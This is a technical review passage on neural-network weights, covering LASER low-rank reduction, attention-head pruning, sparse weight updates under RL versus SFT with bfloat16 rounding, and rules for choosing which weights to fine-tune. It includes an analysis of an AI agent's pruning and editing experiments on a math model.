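3. Measure the model's accuracy on 20% of a task's questions, and repeat with other matrices, layers and shares.
4. Test the best choice on the other 80% of the questions.

Sharma and colleagues applied this to three language models and eight tasks. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly before and after the reduction.

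| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-J (6 billion weights) | Llama-2 (7 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts from Wikipedia) | 17.3 → 19.3 | 13.1 → 24.0 | 35.6 → 37.6 |
| HotPotQA (questions with long answers) | 6.1 → 6.7 | 19.6 → 19.5 | 16.5 → 17.2 |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 50.0 → 52.3 | 50.2 → 56.2 | 59.3 → 64.5 |
| Gender from a short biography | 87.5 → 93.7 | 70.9 → 97.5 | 75.5 → 88.4 |
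| Profession from a short biography | 64.5 → 72.5 | 75.6 → 82.1 | 85.0 → 86.7 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 56.2 → 56.2 | 54.9 → 55.6 | 50.5 → 56.2 |
| Epistemic reasoning (logic and reading) | 37.1 → 41.8 | 37.1 → 38.3 | 44.8 → 63.4 |
| WikidataQA (facts) | 28.0 → 30.7 | 51.8 → 65.9 | 59.5 → 62.0 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases. The reduction was chosen without using the test questions, so the gains do not come just from picking the luckiest of many attempts. Reducing several layers of GPT-J together brought its CounterFact accuracy to 29.2%.

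However, Sharma and colleagues had to find the best reduction separately for each model and task. This search needs questions from the task with known answers, although they say that LASER needs no additional data. On CounterFact, the largest gains came from applying LASER to the later feed-forward layers of GPT-J, while applying it to early ones made the model worse.

The reductions also made the models worse in some ways. GPT-J's perplexity on its own training text rose from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0, depending on which kind of feed-forward matrix was reduced. In six of the 24 cases, the loss on the task itself got worse. For example, GPT-J's accuracy at identifying gender rose by 26.6 points, but its loss rose from 3.86 to 4.20. Accuracy on this task depends only on whether the right answer is more probable than the alternatives, so it can improve even if the right answer becomes less probable.

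### What the discarded components do

Many of the questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after the reduction were about facts that rarely appeared in its training text. Before the reduction, it often answered them with a common word such as "the" or "of". To see what the discarded components contributed, Sharma and colleagues rebuilt the matrix from those components alone. The model then gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language when asked for someone's mother tongue. The researchers suggest that the large and small components push the model towards different answers, and that it outputs a common word when the two are combined.

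*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) gives a more specific explanation. Feed-forward layers tend to learn which words usually follow the latest word, whereas attention layers learn to use information from earlier in the text. After "Madrid is located in", the language model Pythia-1B gave "the" a probability of 49.9% and "Spain" 7.9%. After a LASER reduction, "the" fell to 2.7% and "Spain" rose to 30.0%.

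They tested this explanation by training a small two-layer model on artificial sequences. In each sequence, a trigger token was followed half the time by a target token, which differed between sequences, and half the time by a generic token, which was always the same. The model could predict the generic token just by recognising the trigger, but to predict the target it had to find an earlier trigger in the sequence and identify what had followed it.

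The model learned the generic token first and mostly stored it in the second feed-forward layer. The second attention layer learned to attend to the target and not to the generic token. The complete model gave the generic token a probability of about 50%, as it should. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the target a probability of about 98%.

Whether that layer was harmful depends on the test. Chen and colleagues tested the model on sequences without the generic token, and there removing the layer clearly improved the model. But in training, the generic token was the right answer half the time. On such data, a model that gives each of the two answers a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69. If the model without the layer still gave the target a probability of 98%, it could give the generic token at most 2%, and its average loss would be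 at least 1.97.

Likewise, "the" after "Madrid is located in" is a wrong answer to a geography question but a reasonable continuation of the sentence, which could go on "the centre of Spain". The discarded components make the model better at predicting ordinary text and worse at giving the short factual answers that the test requires. This fits the small rise in GPT-J's perplexity.

### Removing attention heads

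Removing whole parts of a model has also raised scores on reasoning tests, though some of the largest reported gains depend on choosing the part after seeing the results. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) switched off attention heads one at a time in four language models and tested each version on the 500 problems of MATH500. In its main example, removing one head from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B raised accuracy on counting and probability from 63% to 79%.

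They had tried 48 heads in that model and chosen the best by its score on the same problems. Scores in this category move in steps of about 2.6 percentage points, which implies about 38 problems and a gain of about six. With so many heads and so few problems, the best result would probably look like an improvement even if removing a head did not help on average.

Removing another head raised accuracy on counting and probability to 82% but lowered accuracy on precalculus from 66% to 59%. Scores rose in three of the seven subjects and fell in the other four. A few heads were indispensable. Removing one in the first layer lowered the model's accuracy on algebra from 91% to 6%.

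Nguyen and colleagues then developed SPRINT, a method that predicts which heads to switch off for a given problem. They trained it on 1,500 problems and tested it on separate problems from MATH500 and GSM8K. For each problem, SPRINT selects N heads and produces N answers, each with a different one of those heads switched off. The problem counts as solved if any of the answers is correct. For nearly every N, SPRINT solved more problems than the complete model did when it was sampled N times.

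This is a gain on new problems, but it doesn't show that the heads were generally harmful. If two versions of a model each solve a different half of the problems, together they solve all of them, even if neither is better than the original. The variety of answers therefore explains at least part of the benefit when N is above 1. SPRINT also did better with a single answer, but it always used the most probable next token, while the complete model's answers were sampled randomly. A fairer test would use the most probable token for both. Nguyen and colleagues tested only mathematics, so they could not tell whether other abilities suffered.

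Other reports that pruning improves reasoning compare one pruned model with another. The largest relative gain Sheth and colleagues report for their head-based score is 61%, on science questions. That gain is over a model pruned with Wanda, and their pruned model still did worse than the unpruned one.

It is also hard to find individual neurons that help or harm reasoning. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that the effects of single neurons cancel out, so importance cannot be located in groups smaller than about 100 neurons. It also reports that neurons important for reasoning could not be separated from those important in general. Measuring importance by the probability of the final answer was especially misleading in models that write out their reasoning. Pruning by that measure destroyed their accuracy on reasoning problems while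 barely changing perplexity. A list of supposedly harmful neurons could therefore be mostly measurement error, unless removing them also helps on new problems.

### An AI agent as pruner and editor

*Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, November 2026) describes experiments in which an AI agent modified Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In the pruning task, the agent had to remove as many feed-forward neurons as possible without lowering the model's scores by more than a small margin. It could check its work on one set of problems, but two other sets stayed hidden until the end.

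Some pruned models seemed to improve. After the agent removed 22% of the neurons, the model's success rate on the 50 simpler differential equations in the visible set rose from 92% to 100%, but its success rate on harder, second-order equations fell from 88% to 72%. With 12.5% of the neurons removed, success on second-order equations rose from 84% to 90% in one hidden set and fell from 81% to 79% in the other, which looks more like chance than a real gain.

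The agent also pruned the model for a task the model was bad at, classifying short comments by emotion. In one run, the agent removed 55% of the neurons. The table gives the model's F1 score (a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1), taking the most probable of seven labels as the model's answer.

| | Visible set | First hidden set | Second hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.190 | 0.179 | 0.197 |
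| 55% of neurons removed | 0.215 | 0.178 | 0.150 |

The pruned model improved on the visible set, but it did no better on the first hidden set and clearly worse on the second. It had also nearly lost the ability to answer in its own words, naming one of the seven emotions in only 7% of its answers to the first hidden set, down from 39%. Nobody had asked the agent to preserve that ability, and the score it was tracking did not reflect the loss.

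In a separate task, the agent could change weights instead of removing neurons. On differential equations, it aimed to raise BLEU, which measures how closely the text of an answer matches a reference answer. Changing at most 0.0084% of the weights raised BLEU on second-order equations in the first hidden set by 24 to 32%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the visible set, so the gain depended on which changes the agent made. The model did not solve more equations, and BLEU rose because the changes made it write formulas in the same style as the reference answers.

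In three runs, the edits for emotion classification raised the F1 score of the model's own answers from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451 on the first hidden set, and by similar amounts on the second. In two of the runs, the agent changed only seven rows of the matrix that converts the model's internal values into words, one row for each emotion. Koltcov and colleagues got similar scores by calculating new values for such rows with a standard statistical method, but random changes to them did not help. The model already had information about the emotions that it was not using in its answers. The rows needed different values to connect that information to the answers, and deleting them would not have done this.

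### Three meanings of "harmful"

The evidence is strongest for weights that are harmful on one task. LASER's gains held on new questions from the same task, and so did the gain Ali and colleagues reported from removing neurons that strongly influence a model's answers. This can happen when a part of the model that helps predict ordinary text interferes with a narrower test, as Chen and colleagues' experiments show. But most of these experiments removed patterns or groups of neurons, so they do not show that individual weights are harmful, even on one task.

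There is also good evidence that memorising noise can make a network perform worse, at least in image classifiers trained on many wrong labels. In that case the harm does not come from an identifiable set of weights, because deleting weights at random and then retraining works about as well as choosing which weights to delete.

None of these experiments shows that a trained model contains weights that make it worse at everything. To show that, researchers would have to choose a set of weights using some tasks, remove it without retraining, and find that the model also improves on unrelated tasks and ordinary text. But LASER needs a new search for each task, and its reductions slightly worsened GPT-J's predictions of ordinary text.

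There is also a theoretical reason to expect few weights that make a trained network perform worse. If shrinking a weight lowered the loss on most of the training data, training would tend to shrink it. Some could still exist, because training follows the effect of small changes, and deleting a weight could lower the loss even if shrinking it slightly would raise it. A weight that helps on the training data could also do harm on the data the network is used on, if the two differ.

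Tian and Lyu's claim that some weights harm a trained network, which they use to argue for selective updates, is therefore too general. If part of a model hurts one task and helps others, permanently deleting it improves the first task but worsens the others. Switching it off only for the task it hurts avoids this problem, but requires knowing which task the model is doing.

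## Which weights change when a language model is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning normally allows every weight to change. If only a few do, an update may need to change only a few. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning (RL). They counted a weight as unchanged if its value moved by no more than 0.00001, and called the share of unchanged weights the update sparsity. It was 68.5% to 96% after RL, but only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). An unchanged weight keeps its old value, so high update sparsity does not mean that the model contains many zeros.

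The RL models came from seven training methods. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, still had 86% of its weights unchanged after about 8,000 training steps, so short training does not seem to explain the result. In another run, which Mukherjee and colleagues followed step by step, the share of unchanged weights fell at first and then levelled off at around 80%.

Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights. The exceptions were the small normalisation layers, which rescale values between the other layers and hardly changed.

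The changes also had almost full rank, averaging over 99% of the maximum in four models after RL. The rank of a matrix is the number of components, as defined in the previous section, needed to rebuild it exactly. A change to few weights can still have high rank. Changing only the 1,000 weights on the diagonal of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix alters 0.1% of the weights but gives a change of rank 1,000, the highest possible, while adding the same number to all million weights gives a change of rank 1.

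Scattered changes nearly always have full rank, even if most of their components are tiny, so full rank is weak evidence that a change is spread over many components. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) instead measured how much of the difference between two versions of a 64-layer model, trained with RL to write code, lay in its largest components. The ten largest accounted for only 10 to 19% of the squared difference in each layer, so the difference was spread over many components. It was also spread almost evenly over the layers. However, swapping layers between the two versions showed that the middle 32 layers accounted for the whole difference in behaviour, while the first 16 and last 16 had almost no effect. The size of the change in a layer's weights is therefore a poor guide to how much the change matters.

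### Training only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues next asked whether the unchanged weights had mattered to training. Their test had three steps:

1. Train a model normally.
2. Make a mask of the weights that changed.
3. Return to the original model and repeat the training with all the other weights frozen.

The experiments used DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and PRIME, which scores the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. Training only the masked weights matched or beat normal training on every test. With DPO, the average score was 41.9%, compared with 40.3% for normal training. With PRIME, accuracy on MATH500 was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for normal training, but that difference is only 12 problems out of 500 and could be chance.

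The final weights were also nearly the same as after normal training. With DPO, 94% of them agreed to within 0.00001, and all agreed to within 0.0001. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the weights were frozen in the second run and had barely moved in the first.

The main practical problem is that finding the mask requires a full training run. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest reusing masks, because separate runs changed many of the same weights. When only the random seed differed, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. A mask from the first run would leave out about 40% of the weights that changed in the second. They did not test a random mask of the same size, so the experiment shows that the changed weights were enough for training, but not that other weights would have done worse.

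### Changes that rounding hides

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the sparsity mostly reflects how computers store weights. Most large models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with their size, and is 2^(e−7) for values between 2^e and 2^(e+1).

Near 0.02, the values the computer can store are about 0.00012 apart. It rounds to the nearest one, so a change of less than about 0.00006 is lost. Near 0.0005, the gap is about 0.000004, so a change of 0.000002 is enough to alter the stored value.

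Training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in a more precise 32-bit format, where small changes can add up. A typical RL step moves a weight by about 0.000003. A weight near 0.02 needs about 20 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changes, while a weight near 0.0005 can change after one. If the steps keep reversing direction, the bfloat16 value may never change, even though the 32-bit copy changes at every step.

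Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many weights change at each step of RL in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but only about 1% of the bfloat16 values changed. A higher learning rate would make more of the updates large enough to change these values, but in their tests RL became unstable at rates above about 0.000005.

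Other groups found the same pattern. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that one step changed 1.12% of the stored weights in Qwen3-4B, spread over almost every matrix. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) notes that nearly all the 32-bit values can change while about 99% of the bfloat16 values do not. Engineers who train a model on one set of computers and run it on another therefore need to send only the changed values. Miahi and Belilovsky cut the data they sent by a factor of more than 100 this way.

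More weights change over a whole run than in one step, and Mukherjee and colleagues missed some of them by using a fixed tolerance of 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are closer together than that, so a weight could move to a different stored value and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues instead count a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is identical. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found 77.4% of the weights unchanged with the fixed tolerance, while Zhu and colleagues found 53.8% with their stricter rule.

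With the stricter rule, Zhu and colleagues found that RL left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6 to 19% unchanged. RL therefore does change fewer weights than SFT, although it changes more than the earlier figures indicated. The most direct comparison is between two versions of Qwen3-14B with similar mathematical ability, in which RL left 68.3% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 18.8%.

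Zhu and colleagues tested whether rounding caused the sparsity by raising the learning rate, so that more changes would be large enough to store. They report that the sparsity largely disappeared, though they give no figures. They also cite a study in which using 32-bit weights mostly removed the sparsity but did not improve performance. Training seems to have adjusted nearly all the weights, many by too little to show after rounding, although Mukherjee and colleagues had described most of them as "untouched".

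*What Broke & Why* (2026) shows how much the answer depends on what counts as a change. It counts a weight as changed only if it moves by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. By this measure, RL changed none of a model's 14 billion weights, even though all of them were trainable.

| What counts as a change | Share of weights that RL changed |
|---|---|
| Any difference in the 32-bit copy | Nearly all |
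| Any difference in the bfloat16 value | 8–64% |
| A difference of more than 0.00001 | 4–31.5% |
| A difference of more than 1% of the matrix's standard deviation | None |

The rows come from different sets of models, but the differences between them are mostly due to the definitions.

### Why SFT changes more weights

RL often uses a lower learning rate than SFT, so more of its weight changes disappear in rounding. Its changes are also much smaller overall. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) measured the total size of each update as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, and found an average of about 0.03 for RL and 7.4 for SFT.

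The training data also seem to matter. In RL, a model usually learns from its own outputs, while SFT often uses answers the model would have been unlikely to write. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, much like RL, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged, close to the result for ordinary SFT. Removing two common safeguards that keep RL from changing a model too fast made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged instead of 69.8%). However, many of their comparisons used published models with different training settings, so they do not fully separate the effect of the data from that of the learning rate.

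*Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) offers a reason why a model's own outputs should produce small gradients. After "She drank a cup of", a model might give high probabilities to "tea" and "coffee". If increasing a weight raises both words' scores by the same amount, their relative probabilities stay the same, so the weight hardly affects the model's output. The paper shows that a weight's Fisher information at one position in the text equals the variance, across possible next words, of how much each word's score changes with the weight. This variance is small when the scores of all the likely words change by similar amounts.

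They also prove that Fisher information limits the gradient. For RL, the average gradient gᵢ of weight i satisfies

|gᵢ| ≤ s√Fᵢ,

where Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information and s measures how much the reward varies between answers to the same prompt. If a model solves every problem half the time and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer, s is 0.5. A weight with Fisher information of 0.0001 then has an average gradient of at most 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.

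Before training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, Zhang and colleagues compared the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher information and the 1% with the largest gradients. The two sets shared 47.4% of their weights, compared with 1% expected by chance. But the weights with the largest gradients may not change the most during training. Adam scales each weight's step by that weight's recent gradients, so a weight with small gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients.

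### Do separate runs change the same weights?

Zhu and colleagues also found that different RL runs tend to change the same weights. They compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model with different data and methods. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In the layer they report, this ratio averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along certain rows or columns of the matrices.

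Wu and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They tried to merge pairs of RL models by combining their weights, and found that the weight changes from separate runs were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity close to zero. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes have the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated.) They conclude that each run finds its own shortcut more or less at random. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* similarly reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.00001 between RL changes for different tasks.

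But changes can be orthogonal and still affect the same weights. If one run changes two weights by +1 and +1, and another changes the same two by +1 and −1, the cosine similarity between the changes is zero. Wu and colleagues' figures suggest that something like this happened. In one pair of 7-billion-weight models, the first run changed 14.3% of the weights and the second changed 23.3%. By chance, both runs would have changed the same 3.3% of all weights (0.143 × 0.233). They actually shared 11.5%, about four fifths of the weights that the first run changed. About half of the shared weights (5.6% of all weights) moved in opposite directions, as they would if each run's direction were random.

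Two fine-tuned models sometimes change the same weights in related directions. In a mathematics model and a programming model, each with 1.5 billion weights, 18.5% of the weights had changed in both, and only about a tenth of these had moved in opposite directions. Such close agreement could also mean that the two models shared some of their training.

The changes in the first pair of models were incompatible even though they shared locations. When Wu and colleagues averaged the two models' weights, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell to 63.0%, below the models' separate scores (72.5% and 80.1%) and the score of the model they started from (71.5%). Averaging two SFT models gave 71.9%, well above the average of their separate scores (58.5%). Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that SFT models merge well, but merging only brought accuracy back to about the original model's level,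 because one of the two SFT models had become much worse at mathematics.

The set of changed weights also grows during training. *PRISM* (2026) followed RL runs for 960 steps and found that the number of changed weights kept increasing, although most of the movement happened in the first 200 to 400 steps. This counts against Mukherjee and colleagues' picture of a small, consistently active set of weights. It fits better with Zhu and colleagues' measurements, in which the number also grew but the same rows and columns continued to have the most changes.

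### Why some places change more than others

These studies broadly agree that RL changes fewer stored values than ordinary SFT and that the changes reach nearly every matrix. Those that compare locations also find more overlap between runs than chance would produce, or report figures that imply it. The disagreement is about the cause. Zhu and colleagues give an explanation in three parts:

1. **RL takes small steps.** Each step keeps the model's output probabilities close to what they were, partly because the model learns from its own outputs. This limits how far the weights can move.
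2. **The pretrained model steers the steps.** The limit applies to changes in the output, so it leaves more room for weights to which the output is less sensitive. Since the shift is about ½Fδ², a limit of 0.0002 lets a weight with Fisher information of 100 move by 0.002, and one with Fisher information of 1 by 0.02.
3. **Rounding hides the smallest changes.** This makes a general tendency look like a sharp division between changed and unchanged weights.

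The second part is the hardest to test, because measuring curvature in a large model takes too much computation. Zhu and colleagues used "principal weights" as a stand-in, which they found by rebuilding each matrix from its largest singular components and selecting the largest entries of the result. In the small matrix that the previous section split into two components, three weights have a size of 1. When the matrix is rebuilt from the larger component alone, its largest entry is 1.2, at the weight from the first input to neuron B, so that would be the principal weight.

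RL changed principal weights less often than expected by chance, and small weights more often. When Zhu and colleagues excluded principal weights that were also small, the overlap between principal weights and changed weights fell further. They take this as evidence that RL avoids sensitive directions, but rounding alone could produce the same pattern, because the remaining principal weights are larger and need larger updates before their stored values change.

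Rounding could also explain some of the overlap between runs. Suppose half the weights are small and have a 60% chance of changing visibly in any run, while the large half have a 20% chance. Each run changes 40% of the weights. Two runs with nothing else in common would share half of their changed weights, rather than the 40% expected by chance, because both mostly change small weights. Neither Mukherjee and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues accounted for weight size in the chance levels they used.

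Zhu and colleagues also compared the largest singular components before and after training. RL barely altered them, while SFT altered them much more. But SFT changes the weights far more overall, and a small enough change in any direction leaves these components almost intact. Comparing RL's changes with random changes of the same size would have shown whether RL avoids these components.

Their strongest evidence comes from an experiment on two layers of Qwen3-4B. They rotated the weights in parts of both layers, and also rearranged the attention heads in one, without changing the model's output. They then trained the altered model with RL and compared which weights changed with those that changed in an unaltered model. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers but stayed high in the others.

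The locations therefore depend on how the pretrained weights are arranged, but the experiment does not show that sensitivity is the reason. Rearranging the heads moves the same weights to new positions, so the overlap would fall even if sensitivity played no part. Rotation also changes the size of individual weights, which determines which updates are lost to rounding. Zhu and colleagues' experiments that train only chosen weights test the sensitivity explanation more directly.

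Zhu and colleagues' explanation that RL avoids sensitive directions seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that gradients are largest where Fisher information is high. But Zhang and colleagues compared sensitivity with gradients, while Zhu and colleagues compared a substitute for sensitivity with stored changes, which also depend on Adam and rounding. A sensitive weight could have a large gradient and still show no stored change, because rounding can remove the update if the weight itself is large. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure each weight's Fisher information and compare it with how far the weight's 32-bit copy moves.

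### Undoing the largest changes from SFT

Counting the weights that change does not show how many of the changes help. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B to answer factual questions about places, and found that resetting the most-changed weights to their pretrained values often improved its accuracy.

They summarise the result by writing that up to 90% of the "parameter updates" do not add to the model's knowledge. This does not mean 90% of the weights. They measure each weight's relative change,

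r = |new value − old value| / |old value|,

and add up these numbers over the whole model. The 20% of weights with the largest relative changes account for about 92% of the total, and the top 1% alone for about 71%. The "90%" is therefore a share of the total relative change, and it belongs to about a fifth of the weights.

Relative change also gives tiny weights a lot of influence. A weight that goes from 0.00001 to 0.00003 has a relative change of 2. One that goes from 0.02 to 0.022 has a relative change of 0.1, although it moved 100 times as far. The figure of 90% does not measure how much of the absolute change was unnecessary.

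The benefit of resetting weights depended heavily on the training data. Ye and colleagues sorted the facts into five groups by how often the pretrained model already completed them correctly, and trained separate models on 240 or 1,920 facts from each group. The table shows accuracy (%) for three of the groups on new questions about the same topics.

| Weights reset | 240 facts, never correct | 240 facts, 25–50% correct | 240 facts, over 75% correct | 1,920 facts, never correct | 1,920 facts, 25–50% correct | 1,920 facts, over 75% correct |
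|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 59.3 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 58.8 | 55.2 |
| 10% | 58.3 | 60.4 | 54.7 | 52.1 | 61.7 | 58.2 |
| 20% | 59.1 | 59.9 | 46.5 | 54.8 | 62.2 | 58.7 |
| 40% | 59.8 | 42.4 | 23.8 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 56.5 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Resetting weights gave the largest gain, 10.5 points, after training on 1,920 facts that the model had never completed correctly. The gain came mostly from undoing damage that the extra training had done to what the model already knew. Accuracy was 55.3% after training on 240 such facts and 45.0% after training on 1,920, and resetting 40% of the weights brought it back to 55.4%. On the facts that the pretrained model knew best, the model trained on 1,920 unknown facts scored 83.5%, compared with 93.2% for the one trained on 1,920 well-known facts.

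Repair does not explain every gain from resetting weights. After training on 1,920 facts that the model had sometimes completed correctly, resetting 20% of the weights raised accuracy to 62.2%, higher than any model in the table trained on 240 facts. It also raised that model's accuracy on its own training questions from 83.4% to 89.1%. For the model trained on unknown facts, accuracy on the training questions fell slightly, from 16.6% to 15.2%, so resetting may have erased some of the few facts it had learned.

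Resetting too many weights sharply reduced accuracy. When Ye and colleagues reset 20% of the weights in a model trained on 240 well-known facts, its accuracy fell by 7.5 points. Two of the five models trained on 1,920 facts collapsed at 40%, to 22.1% and 6.9%, and every model collapsed at 60%. The models probably lost the ability to answer in the required form more than they lost knowledge, since the original Llama model could complete many of these facts before fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 59.6% when they reset 10% of the weights, but fell to zero at 40%.

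Some of the essential changes were in the first layers. Resetting the first four layers reduced accuracy to below 22% in four of the five models tested this way, while resetting any four consecutive middle layers had little effect. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, however, the difference between the two RL models was in the middle layers, so the layers that matter seem to depend on the task and the kind of training.

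Ye and colleagues found that their method did better than LoRA and than ordinary SFT on mixed data. They did not try resetting randomly chosen weights, or shrinking all the changes by the same proportion. Either might have worked just as well if the problem was simply that training had moved the model too far. Their results show that SFT can change a model more than is useful, especially when the training data contains many unfamiliar facts, but not that the most-changed weights were the wrong ones to train.

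## Should adaptation change the important weights or the unimportant ones?

Engineers can decide before training which weights may change, and freeze the rest. This saves memory, because Adam stores two extra numbers for every weight it trains. Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT the Veil for the Truth*, cut that storage for LLaMA-2-7B from 27 gigabytes to 1.3 by training only 5% of the weights. Freezing most of a model may also preserve its existing abilities. Some published rules for choosing which weights to train select the important ones, while others deliberately avoid them.

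The six-weight network shows how the rules differ. Suppose it outputs 4 for the input (1, 2) but should output 5, while its output of 8 for (2, 1) should stay the same. The fourth and fifth columns of the table give absolute values.

| Weight | Value | Slope of the loss | Slope × value | Slope ÷ value | New value that fixes the error | Output for (2, 1) after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
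| First input to A | 1 | −4 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Second input to A | 0.5 | −8 | 4 | 16 | 0.75 | 8.5 |
| A's outgoing weight | 2 | −4 | 8 | 2 | 2.5 | 9.25 |
| B's outgoing weight | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | – |

Changing the largest weight can't fix the error on (1, 2), because B is switched off there. Slope times value, the first-order estimate of removal importance, is highest for A's outgoing weight. Slope divided by value is highest for the weight on A's second input. This is also the smallest weight, and changing it disturbs the answer on (2, 1) least. This is because the second input is only 1 there, compared with 2 in the example that needs fixing, not because the weight is small.

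### Training the important weights

LIFT, a method from Liu and colleagues, trains only the principal weights, which are the 5% that are largest in an approximation of each matrix that keeps only its largest singular components. Training changes the matrix, so LIFT repeats the selection periodically. LIFT builds on LASER, which improved some answers by discarding the smaller components. If those components mostly carry generic predictions, the weights that remain large without them should carry the knowledge a task needs.

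To check that principal weights matter, Liu and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size (0.01) to chosen weights in LLaMA-2-7B. Noise in the principal weights sharply raised perplexity, and the probability of "Spain" fell to zero after the prompt "Madrid is located in the country of". In a version of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic, accuracy also fell to zero. The same noise in weights chosen by other rules had little effect.

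They conclude that fine-tuning should focus on the principal weights. However, the noise test shows only that random changes to these weights do a lot of damage, which could equally be a reason to leave them alone. It doesn't measure how well the weights can be trained. Training results are better evidence, and the table gives them as average accuracy in per cent (for DeBERTa, an average of several kinds of score).

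| Model and tasks | All weights trained | LoRA | LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, common sense | 83.5 | 81.3 | 84.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, common sense | 86.6 | 83.5 | 87.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, arithmetic | 68.7 | 68.0 | 69.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 76.5 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, arithmetic | 72.8 | 72.9 | 73.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, arithmetic | 80.2 | 79.4 | 81.8 |
| DeBERTa-v3, language understanding | 88.4 | 87.6 | 89.2 |

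LIFT beat full fine-tuning in every comparison, by 0.4 to 1.6 points. Just over half of the largest gain came from AQuA, one of the seven arithmetic tests, where LIFT answered about 15 more questions correctly. Liu and colleagues report that training the largest weights without first rebuilding the matrix worked poorly.

*NeuroAda* adapts the largest weights, but it selects them separately for each neuron so that every neuron can change. With one incoming weight per neuron, it trains 0.016 to 0.020% of the model, and with 20 it trains 0.33 to 0.40%. It keeps each chosen weight frozen and trains a second number, initially zero, that is added to the weight.

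With 20 weights per neuron, LLaMA-3-8B averaged 87.3% on the common-sense tests, close to LIFT's 87.9%. These results don't show which rule is better, because the two papers report different scores for the same baseline. LoRA scored 83.5% on this model in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 80.8% in the comparison with NeuroAda, which took most of its baseline scores from earlier papers. That 2.7-point gap is larger than LIFT's lead over full fine-tuning.

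### Training the small weights

Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, argue instead for changing the small weights. When they fine-tuned a language model (BERT) and an image classifier (ViT-Large), they found that the weights with the largest gradients were mostly small. In training from scratch, this pattern was weaker at first and became stronger as training went on. Their explanation is that large weights encode what the model learned in pretraining, while small ones are free to adapt.

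Zhou and colleagues measured the pattern by dividing the median size of the 0.01% of weights with the largest gradients by the size of the largest weight among the 80% with the smallest gradients. The ratio was 0.04 to 0.20 in a small image classifier and 0.009 to 0.07 in the large one. They take the lower ratio as a sign that the pattern is stronger in over-parameterised models.

But this ratio would be well below 1 even if weights and gradients were unrelated, because it compares a median with a maximum. Among a million weights drawn from a bell curve, the median size is 0.67 standard deviations and the largest is about 4.9, which gives a ratio of 0.14. The small classifier's figures are close to what chance could produce. The large classifier's figures are lower, but it has more weights, so its maximum is likely to be more extreme.

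The smallest weights and those with the largest gradients are also far from being the same set. In ViT-Large, the smallest 10% of weights did not include all of the 0.001% with the largest gradients. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless found that training the small weights worked better than training those with the largest gradients. Their optimiser, NanoAdam, repeatedly selects the smallest weights during training, without using gradients to choose them. They report that it allowed higher learning rates, generalised better than several memory-saving optimisers, and reduced forgetting when a model learned tasks in sequence.

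They also prove that training small weights can work in a simple case. A two-layer network first learns one task, then a second task that equals the first plus the output of one extra neuron. If the trained network has a nearly idle neuron whose outgoing weight has the right sign, the network learns the new task when only that neuron is trained.

The proof depends on how the new task relates to the old one. If every correct answer doubled instead, the large neurons would have to change, or the spare neuron would have to reproduce everything they do. In the proof, old knowledge counts as preserved if the large neurons stay fixed, but the old answers can still change because the spare neuron adds to the output on any old input that activates it.

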